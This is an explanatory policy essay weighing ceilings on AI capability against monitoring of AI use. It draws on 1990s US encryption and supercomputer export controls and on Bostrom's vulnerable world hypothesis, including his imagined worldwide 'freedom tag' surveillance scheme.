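# Capping general AI capability as an alternative to monitoring its use

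## Ceilings on AI capability and monitoring of AI use

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do original research, such as finding unknown flaws in software and helping to search for drugs. The same abilities can help somebody make a weapon. Governments and AI companies have two main ways to address this risk. The first is a ceiling, which limits how capable an AI system developers may build or release by restricting computing power, training content or access. The second is monitoring of use, which means observing what people ask AI systems to do in order to detect, block or punish harmful use.

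The choice between capping AI capability and monitoring its use is roughly, as people often describe it, a choice between losing benefits and losing privacy. But enforcing a ceiling also means watching chips, training runs or researchers.

### Training and inference

To train a model, a developer feeds billions or trillions of examples to a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers called weights, and an algorithm slightly changes the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. The main stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer or carry out a task. A rule on training the largest models affects a small number of developers, whereas inference goes on all day and has almost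 a billion users by the report's count.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), in a training run. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures speed in operations per second. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the safety report described in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A cluster of chips running at a steady 10^20 FLOPS would perform that many operations in a million seconds, a little under twelve days.

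Many developers keep their models' weights on their own machines and sell access. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it where the developer cannot see how it is used. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards far more easily than they could with a closed model.

One common safeguard is a classifier, a program that reads requests to a model or its answers and blocks or redirects those it scores as dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes that classifiers do not change the knowledge stored in the model. A user who gets past the classifier can therefore still get that knowledge from the model.

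### Entanglement

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (April 2026) described testing a new Anthropic model on software security. They put the model in an isolated container with a program's source code and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check the guess, and wrote a bug report with a working demonstration of the attack. One search found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. OpenBSD's maintainers can use that report to repair the flaw, but an attacker could also use it to exploit the flaw.

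Entanglement means that a dangerous ability and a beneficial one rest on the same underlying skill, so limiting one limits the other. According to Carlini and colleagues, general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy made an Anthropic model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for attack. In biology, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states that a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism can also identify a therapy.

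Defensive and offensive skill are less closely linked at some levels of capability than at others. A month earlier, Anthropic had rated its model Opus 4.6 far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. A ceiling at the level of Opus 4.6 would therefore have preserved a fair amount of ability to repair flaws and very little ability to exploit them. It would also have left the OpenBSD flaw for someone else to find, and it is hard to see how anyone could have chosen that level before training the next model.

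### Why a narrow ban may not hold

A developer can try to block only a dangerous application by deleting hazardous texts before training, or by applying "unlearning" afterwards, which is further training meant to suppress particular knowledge. But the model keeps its general ability and the related harmless science, and may be able to work out what is missing. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild a removed chemical synthesis route by recombining benign knowledge that it kept.

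A user can also supply knowledge that was left out of a model's training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without texts on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). The models resisted extensive retraining on such texts, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the text they were given.

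The software flaws are the clearest evidence that a model can produce dangerous knowledge that no one put into it, since nobody had known of them and the model cannot have memorised them. The problem also extends to technologies a model helps to invent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses the guarantees a state might offer its rivals about its AI, notes that these guarantees might have to cover such technologies too, at the risk of blocking beneficial research.

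If a narrow ban has these gaps, society can limit AI's general capability, monitor how people use it, strengthen its defences against the resulting harm, or accept the risk.

How badly a narrow ban would fail is less certain. Barez and colleagues describe what models may do, and the *Deep Ignorance* models were small, at 6.9 billion weights. Software is also close to the worst case, because a model can test its guesses immediately and cheaply. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. Testing a guess about a pathogen requires a laboratory, so a narrow ban could hold in biology for some years after it has failed in software, though a model that can direct laboratory work would shorten that time.

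### Three kinds of ceiling

A ceiling on training compute forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) calls compute a pragmatic, indirect proxy for risk. An inspector can count compute before the model exists, whereas tests require a finished model and miss dangers that no tester thought of. Some laws already use compute thresholds to trigger extra scrutiny. But better training methods reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed ceiling allows more capability every year and regulators have to keep lowering it. Some gains also come from longer computation at inference, which a ceiling on training compute does not limit.

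A compute ceiling does not catch small specialised models either. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug discovery program that penalised toxic molecules, and reversed the penalty. According to *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023), the program then took a few hours on a 2015 MacBook to list over 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX.

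A ceiling on what a model is taught relies on filtering training data or on unlearning, and it is the kind of ceiling most affected by the entanglement of harmful and useful abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that unlearning can make models safer but sacrifices some positive uses. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that hazardous and harmless tasks share vocabulary and reasoning pathways, so adjustments that erase one also affect the other. Some abilities are hardly candidates for removal. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the example of coding, which is highly valuable for legitimate work but can also be used in cyberattacks.

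A ceiling on access limits who can use a model's abilities without reducing the abilities themselves. A company might release a model only to a few vetted partners, or open its virology functions only to laboratories it has checked. Vaccine researchers can then keep using the model, but someone must verify who they are, and the restriction loses most of its effect once an open-weight model of equal ability appears.

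### Three places to monitor

The AI company is the party closest to the use of its model. It sees requests and answers, and it can run classifiers, keep logs and close accounts, but it often lacks context. Anderljung and Hazell note that a question about the most effective ways to hack a network could come from a criminal or from the person whose job is to protect that network. They suggest looking at a user's behaviour over many outputs, since a pattern is more informative than a single request.

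Computing providers, which rent out chips, can check who their customers are and how much they rent, much as banks check their customers under "Know Your Customer" rules. These checks can cover people who run open-weight models on rented machines, whom no AI company can monitor, but not people who run small models at home.

The state can demand records from both. Anderljung and Hazell think that logs from a drug-discovery model could let the police stop an attack while it is being prepared, as well as trace the culprit afterwards. The most extreme form of monitoring is the worldwide surveillance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered.

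### Weighing misuse against use

Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses hinders good ones too. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose a way to estimate it, as a product of four ratios:

$$\frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}} \times \frac{\text{share of misuses caught}}{\text{share of uses caught by mistake}} \times \frac{\text{effect on a misuse}}{\text{effect on a use}}$$

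If the result is above 1, the harm the measure prevents outweighs the value it destroys. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in a million serves an attack, and that a classifier blocks 95% of those requests and 0.1% of legitimate ones. The third ratio is then 950, and the classifier is worthwhile if an average misuse does more than about 1,050 times as much harm as an average legitimate use does good. A ceiling that removes the ability for everybody blocks all misuse and all legitimate use, so the third ratio falls to 1 and the harm has to be more than a million times the value. Scam emails do far too little harm to meet that threshold, but an engineered epidemic would easily exceed it. Anderljung and Hazell accordingly reserve limits on capability mostly for cases where the harm is very large, other measures fall short, or a limit can spare legitimate use.

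None of the four ratios in the formula measures privacy, although Anderljung and Hazell list it among the downsides of intervention. For example, a classifier that wrongly blocks one innocent request in a thousand still reads the other 999.

### Scope of monitoring

The scope of monitoring can serve as a separate measure to fill that gap. It covers who is monitored, how many people that is, and what is recorded about them. A large AI company that screens every request monitors all of its users and records the text they type.

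How much monitoring a ceiling on compute requires depends on how it is enforced. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Enforcers have to keep known chips from doing forbidden work, track new chips from the factory, and find hidden chips. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors. Other measures include tamper-proof cameras, registries of chip locations, and reports on what the chips compute. Two proposals would also monitor where AI researchers work.

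Switching the chips off would require less monitoring, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a complete shutdown as very costly because the same chips run services that people depend on. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lets existing services continue, so inspectors must distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. They can do some of this by measuring power draw and network traffic, without reading anyone's conversations.

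That is a much narrower scope than a billion users, at least while dangerous training needs a huge building, but it widens as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but the large facilities it identified held only 15% of the total. Satellites reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts (roughly the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip) but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become intractable.

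### Defence and adaptation

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) instead group ceilings with request filtering as "capability-modifying" interventions, which they say inhibit beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology, or blocks questions about it, a would-be bioterrorist may lose some help, but students and scientists may also lose help with learning about diseases and fighting them.

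Bernardi and colleagues also expect limits on AI capability to get harder to impose. The computing used to train GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. A limit fixed at one level of capability would therefore apply to smaller and smaller actors, perhaps eventually to individual citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues call impractical and undesirable.

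Their alternative is adaptation, which means taking the spread of a capability as given and reducing the damage it does. If a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, the company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train employees to recognise such emails and limit who can open sensitive files (defence), and plant misleading documents so that a thief gains less (remedy). None of this requires reading the criminal's exchanges with the model or making the model worse for other people. For biological risks, the safety report gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA.

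Adaptation also has weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates current efforts as uneven and largely untested, and Anderljung and Hazell doubt that defence can do much against chemical weapons, because there are so many places to attack. Adaptation is also slow. Society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood the harm. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want adaptation alongside limits on capability. They recommend, among other things, a temporary ceiling on access, in which companies release their strongest systems in stages to give everyone else time to prepare.

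## American limits on encryption and fast computers in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States tried both to cap encryption and to monitor its use. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government capped the strength of encryption that American companies could export, and promoted an encryption chip that would let police unlock a conversation when they had legal authority. It also capped the speed of computers that companies could sell to countries such as China and Russia.

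The same computers and encryption could serve civilian and military purposes. Computers that forecast the weather could also simulate a nuclear explosion. Diffie and Landau (2005) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that nobody can distinguish a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer from one good enough for a top-secret message. Both were critics of the controls, and Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, the basis of secure internet commerce.

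### The 40-bit limit

A digital key is a string of ones and zeros, so each added bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try half of the possible keys, on average, to find the right one. Lengthening the key adds almost no work for its user, but going from 40 bits to 56 multiplies the eavesdropper's work by 2^16, or 65,536, and going from 56 to 128 multiplies it again by 2^72, or about 4.7 × 10^21.

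The times below are based on 88 billion guesses a second, the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built in 1998.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

The government had first tried to restrict research. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts that an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The talk went ahead. Export controls worked better, because the law classed cryptography as a munition. A company needed a licence for each product and each named customer. Getting one could take weeks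 or months, and companies that sold through resellers often did not know who the customer was.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, to give quick export approval to products that used approved algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month, so these products were of little use for protecting a business plan that had to stay secret for years.

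The NSA also had reason to dislike the deal, because the agency had an interest in keeping encryption rare as well as weak. Interception equipment must filter out the messages worth recording in a fraction of a second. While few people encrypt, encryption itself is a sign that a message is interesting. If even a few percent of the world's traffic were encrypted, however weakly, the agency would have far too much to store and crack.

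The key-length limit was an unusual kind of cap because its purpose was to preserve surveillance. It also made surveillance possible for others, since a rival company or a foreign government could break a 40-bit key as easily as the NSA could, and without a warrant.

The limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened products sold in the United States. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, according to Diffie and Landau. Making two versions of a product was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting the worse one. Netscape did make two versions of its web browser, with 40-bit and 128-bit encryption. According to Packt, a technical publisher, people copied the strong version to servers in Europe, and others wrote software to switch on the 128-bit encryption already inside the weak one.

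Individuals could ignore the limit. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy whose keys were far longer than the rules permitted. A federal grand jury investigated for over a year and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not challenge its right to do so.

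### The Clipper chip and key recovery

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a voluntary programme to make telephone calls more private while meeting "the legitimate needs of law enforcement". The programme centred on the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed and which encrypted calls with an 80-bit key. The federal standard at the time, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977, used a 56-bit key, so Clipper had almost 17 million times as many possible keys.

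The government would keep a copy of the keys "in escrow", split between two agencies so that neither could decrypt a call alone. EPIC, a privacy organisation, records that Attorney General Janet Reno chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury. Reno also issued procedures for releasing keys to officials with a federal, state or national security wiretap order.

There was a reasonable case for this. In questions and answers that Godwin (1994) circulated, the White House accepted that computer and telephone users needed sound encryption, but said that police also had to be able to understand what they heard on an authorised wiretap. Clipper would have protected callers from criminals and foreign spies much better than DES did, and far better than a 40-bit key. Police would have needed the same legal authority as before. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former top lawyer,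 defended the chip in *Wired* and attributed the opposition to "romantic high-tech anarchism" (reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare, 2005).

The government could lawfully listen only to people under a wiretap order, but it would have held the keys of everyone who used the chip. Those users had to trust two agencies to guard the keys and follow the rules, and buyers outside the United States had little reason to do that. Since the programme was voluntary, anyone with something to hide could buy a different product.

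To make the chip attractive, the White House promised in February 1994 that companies could export products containing it to most countries. Few people bought the chip. According to EFF, the public opposed key escrow in general, security researchers such as Matt Blaze showed that this chip had fundamental flaws, and the proposal had failed by 1996.

The idea came back that autumn under the name "key recovery", because the term "key escrow" had acquired a bad reputation. During 1997 and 1998, companies could export DES products quite freely if they promised to develop systems from which the authorities could recover keys. The government dropped this condition before the two years ended.

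Compulsory monitoring did better than the Clipper chip, which needed millions of people to choose it. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, let the government make telephone carriers build wiretapping into their networks, whether or not their customers liked the idea.

### The end of the encryption limits

In July 1998 EFF announced that its machine had found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. The group had built the machine in under a year for less than $250,000. EFF said American officials had been claiming that governments could not decrypt DES, or that multimillion-dollar computer networks would need months to decrypt one message. EFF (1999) reported that six months later the same machine, working with nearly 100,000 personal computers over the internet, found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

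The government relaxed the rules for 56-bit products in September 1998, two months after the first demonstration. By then customers around the world wanted 128 bits. They could also buy foreign products. A survey that EFF cites had counted 281 that used DES in late 1997.

The Clinton administration still hoped to maintain its encryption controls by getting other countries to adopt similar ones. In 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum for coordinating export controls, agreed to leave mass-market encryption of up to 64 bits uncontrolled, which implied controls on anything stronger. Then details emerged of Echelon, an American-led interception network that targeted commercial satellite links. European governments that had been divided over encryption now agreed they needed protection from American intelligence.

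Pressure also came from Congress, where a bill to free encryption exports passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it in 1999. The administration agreed to loosen the controls before the full House could vote, and so kept its legal power over exports. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, key length no longer mattered much, and widely sold "retail" products needed only a one-time review. Sales to foreign governments, and products meant to protect national communications networks, stayed under tighter control. Those networks were the main target of American interception, so the intelligence agencies kept the limits that were most useful to them.

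Historians have not settled which pressure mattered most. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four explanations that other scholars have proposed for the end of key escrow: the growth of public knowledge about cryptography, constitutional challenges, conflict with Congress, and companies' fear of losing business abroad. Diffie and Landau put the internet first, because it created demand for encryption and made information harder to contain. They also cite open-source software, whose developers are scattered across the world and have no head office for officials to contact.

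They also say that officials could hardly tell the public they wanted to read the messages of friendly countries, so they talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. That argument led to proposals for court-ordered access to individual messages. The NSA's enthusiasm for the proposals faded because it needed to sift foreign traffic in bulk.

The agencies had reason to fear losing sources. Even Diffie and Landau judge that export controls prevented widespread encryption for forty of their fifty years. But the controls did not return after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the threat seemed greatest. Senator Judd Gregg called for new limits on encryption, but he found no support from the Bush administration or in Congress and dropped the idea within weeks. Diffie and Landau saw no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures. They argue that agencies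 learn more about terrorists from who contacts whom, which encryption usually leaves visible, than from the content of messages.

### The limit on computer speed

American officials measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which they calculated from a machine's design. Exporting anything above the limit required a licence. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while Iran, Iraq and North Korea could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel.

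The table combines the history in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) with reviews by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The limits from 1996 onward are those for civilian buyers in the third tier.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Grounds for the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Commerce Department's definition of a high performance computer |
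| 1994 | 1,500 | New machines and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Study predicting that such machines would be widely available by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Mass-market processors expected within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor machines expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clusters of computers expected by the end of 2001 |
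| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32-processor servers expected in early 2002 |

Seven increases raised the limit almost a thousandfold. Military buyers in the third tier faced a lower limit until 2000, starting at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996. In early 2001 a personal computer with a Pentium III processor was rated at 2,637 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls*, testimony by a GAO director (Westin, 2001). That was above the 1996 military limit and more than thirteen times the 1992 limit.

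GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective. The rules covered individual machines, but a buyer could link many uncontrolled ones into a cluster. People had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the limit was 28,000. The expertise to build them existed worldwide, including in China and India. One Indian facility that advertised a new system built from clustered workstations was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers who might divert equipment to weapons of mass destruction.

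MTOPS was also a poor measure because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the machine fetched data from memory and how its parts were connected. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that real performance differed from the calculated figure by a factor of two. A Commerce Department committee examined three replacement measures, but none solved the problem of clusters.

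GAO did not conclude that the government should give up, and its other reviews make the collapse look less inevitable. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) examined the Stanford University study behind the 1996 increase and found no empirical evidence for its claim that fast computers had become "uncontrollable". Few companies outside the United States made them, and those in Japan, Germany and Britain worked under similar export controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) checked the forecast behind the last increase in the table and found that only one of the ten companies expected to be selling 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002 was doing so.

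Clusters were not perfect substitutes either. Specialists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building it, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. A 2001 Defense Department analysis found that a cluster did not match a single fast machine. The State Department nevertheless thought clustering had made the controls hopeless. The limit probably could no longer keep computing power from a determined weapons laboratory, but it could still make that power slower and more awkward to use. The government seems to have given up some of this advantage earlier than it had to.

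The advantage mattered because of nuclear weapons. An Energy Department study that GAO describes found that fast computers would help China's programme most, especially under a nuclear test ban, because a country with data from earlier tests can simulate some of the later ones. India and Pakistan gained such data from their tests in May 1998. Simulations also remove some of the visible activity, such as live tests, that foreign intelligence agencies look for. A new nuclear state would need only personal computers for a crude bomb, so the limit did little to prevent that.

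### Watching the buyers

A limit on sales had little effect without checks on buyers. From 1998 exporters had to notify the government before selling computers above a lower threshold to the third tier. Westin told the Senate that by September 2000 officials had received 3,764 complete notifications and asked for a licence application in 204 cases, 165 of which did not end in a licence. This monitoring was narrow compared with Clipper, since it recorded the buyer and purpose for a few thousand sales of expensive machines.

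The limits on computer exports were also hard to enforce. A company illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million. Inspectors who visited a buyer could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating. China decided when American inspectors could visit, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding, according to GAO.

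Lawful buyers probably lost less under the computer limit than under the encryption limit. After the computer limit rose, export licences for computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15. Manufacturers argued that lost sales would shrink their research budgets and let foreign rivals catch up. However, McLoughlin and Fergusson calculate that China took only about 3% of American exports of computers and components in 2004, after much of the loosening. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted a new unit of computer performance, based on trillions of operations per second.

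### Comparisons with AI chips

The United States now restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, again based on performance. Lewis's essay *H200* cites two faults of the MTOPS limit as a warning: buyers could combine chips that fell below the threshold, and officials had to keep revising it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the current controls cannot by themselves stop buyers from combining weaker chips, detect smuggling through third countries, or verify who uses a chip and for what, all problems familiar from the MTOPS system.

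The comparison fails in some important ways. Researchers in the 1990s could build a useful cluster from ordinary computers, whereas *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers it unlikely that large numbers of home computers could ever do the work of an AI data centre. If so, regulators could concentrate on data centres. Advanced chips also depend on a small number of suppliers. American controls extend to the equipment for making them, notably the lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia dominates the market for the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that Nvidia's dominance may not last, since Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started to design their own chips.

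The same paper warns that plans to build monitoring into AI chips may fail as Clipper did unless they include strong protection against abuse by governments. Such monitoring might, for instance, report a chip's location or shut the chip down when a licence expires. The paper's first suggestion is to monitor only large systems of high-performance AI chips and to exempt gaming chips and ordinary computers. Clipper was meant for telephones, while these systems are too expensive for individuals and most companies.

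A limit that keeps rising need not be a failure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* accepts that any given AI capability will become cheaper, but argues that governing only the most advanced capabilities at any given time is probably enough, because whoever has the most computing power can use it to prepare defences before others catch up. For this approach to work, governments would need to know what each increase in the limit makes possible. When President Clinton raised the computer limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, the accompanying report to Congress covered 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to that speed.

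## Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance

The American controls of the 1990s covered encryption and computers, which already existed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered future inventions and asked what a society would have to do if one of them let almost anybody destroy a city. He concluded that it might have to watch everyone all the time, though he did not recommend this.

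### Easy nuclear weapons

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a nuclear bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines different physics, in which a bomb takes only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

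Szilard cannot keep his discovery secret. Few physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why they should, and telling them spreads the idea. He might persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, but when the government closes the physics departments, the expelled students and professors will wonder why, and some will work out the reason. Physicists in other countries will make the same discovery themselves.

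After a few cities are destroyed, the government bans the ingredients. Civilisation can't do without metal, but the police can confiscate glass and batteries. Pieces of glass will still lie around for years. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, while the authorities enforce the ban with paid informers, raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. Capping access to something as common as glass takes about as much surveillance as watching everyone for signs of bomb-making.

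### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", Bostrom's term for the present world order. He defines it by three features. Governments cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when over 99% of the population strongly opposes the act. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

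Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of the population. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball.

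| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | His main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (Type-1) | An individual or small group can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing |
| Safe first strike (Type-2a) | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| Worse global warming (Type-2b) | Many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
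| Surprising strangelets (Type-0) | A well-meant experiment destroys the planet by accident | More caution, which he considers a weak remedy |

Bostrom's case for mass surveillance rests mostly on the possibility of easy nukes. He supposes that more than one person in a million might belong to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. The more damage a weapon can do, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a germ that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

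A race to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, belongs in the same category as the safe first strike. The leading developer may have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing to somebody less careful. Surveillance of the public would not solve this problem. Bostrom wants a global authority that can regulate such races, and it could impose a ceiling on AI capability, so his proposal is more compatible with ceilings than his paper's best-known passage suggests.

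### Restricting technology

Bostrom considers four responses to a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, and creating effective global governance.

Bostrom calls a general restriction on technological development "exceedingly unpromising". His definition of technology includes scientific ideas and ways of organising people, so stopping its development would mean stopping nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He doubts that anyone could do this, and considers permanent stagnation itself an existential catastrophe.

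Bostrom does favour slowing particular technologies. He calls for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on laser isotope separation, which could make it cheaper to enrich uranium, because he cannot see how slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for bombs being easier to build. Even if every possible invention will arrive eventually, it helps if a vaccine arrives before the virus. Delaying a dangerous technology by one month could matter if the world runs a significant risk every month until it has a defence.

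But a delay does not help much if no defence is ever developed, or if attack permanently keeps its advantage over defence. Censorship is at best a stopgap, because other people can rediscover what a government suppresses. Bostrom mentions the American effort to hold back strong encryption as one failed attempt at suppression.

Bostrom's argument shows that a ceiling on AI is unlikely to be a permanent answer, because people would still draw balls from his urn of possible inventions, only more slowly. Such a ceiling is much narrower than a general end to invention, since human scientists would carry on as before, but it would mean giving up much more than laser isotope separation. Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute, in *Which Future?* (2026), argues that any sufficiently deep understanding of reality can do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of molecular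 biology, and also to nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had only the benefits. A ceiling on AI's general research ability would likewise block benefits along with harms.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom gives up on restriction too early. Repairing a car also looks hopeless to someone who knows nothing about its thousands of parts, but a mechanic has a mental map of what they do and which tend to fail. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in the same way, so that society can find the black balls and leave them in the urn.

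Predicting what an uninvented technology will do is harder than diagnosing a car, because a mechanic has seen broken cars before. Even the American scientists who designed a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 misjudged its yield. They expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two forms of lithium would not react. Still, a partial map of possible technologies might be useful. Nielsen points out that far more technologies are possible than anyone will ever invent, so the choice of what to explore can make a lasting difference.

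Changing people's motives would achieve less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would need. Suppose, for illustration, that the number is equally likely to fall within any of six powers of ten, from one attacker up to a million. Halving the number of willing people then reduces the probability of devastation by only

$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{6} \approx 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. Bostrom reasons in this way and puts the reduction at 5% or 10%.

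### The high-tech panopticon

That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates the most intensive kind of policing with a "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard can see into every cell.

Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night. A "freedom officer" there can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

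People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as in most indoor spaces and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. AI programs and people check the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers of the ways a government could use such a system.

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He assumes the $140 figure and does not calculate it from the prices of cameras and data storage, which he expects to keep falling. He thinks the system could save money by nearly eliminating many crimes.

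Unlike an AI company's screening of requests, the tags would record nearly everything said and done by the entire population, including people who never use AI. Encryption would not protect them, because the tags' cameras could see their screens and keyboards. In a smaller version, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags, but the authorities would then have to know whom to list.

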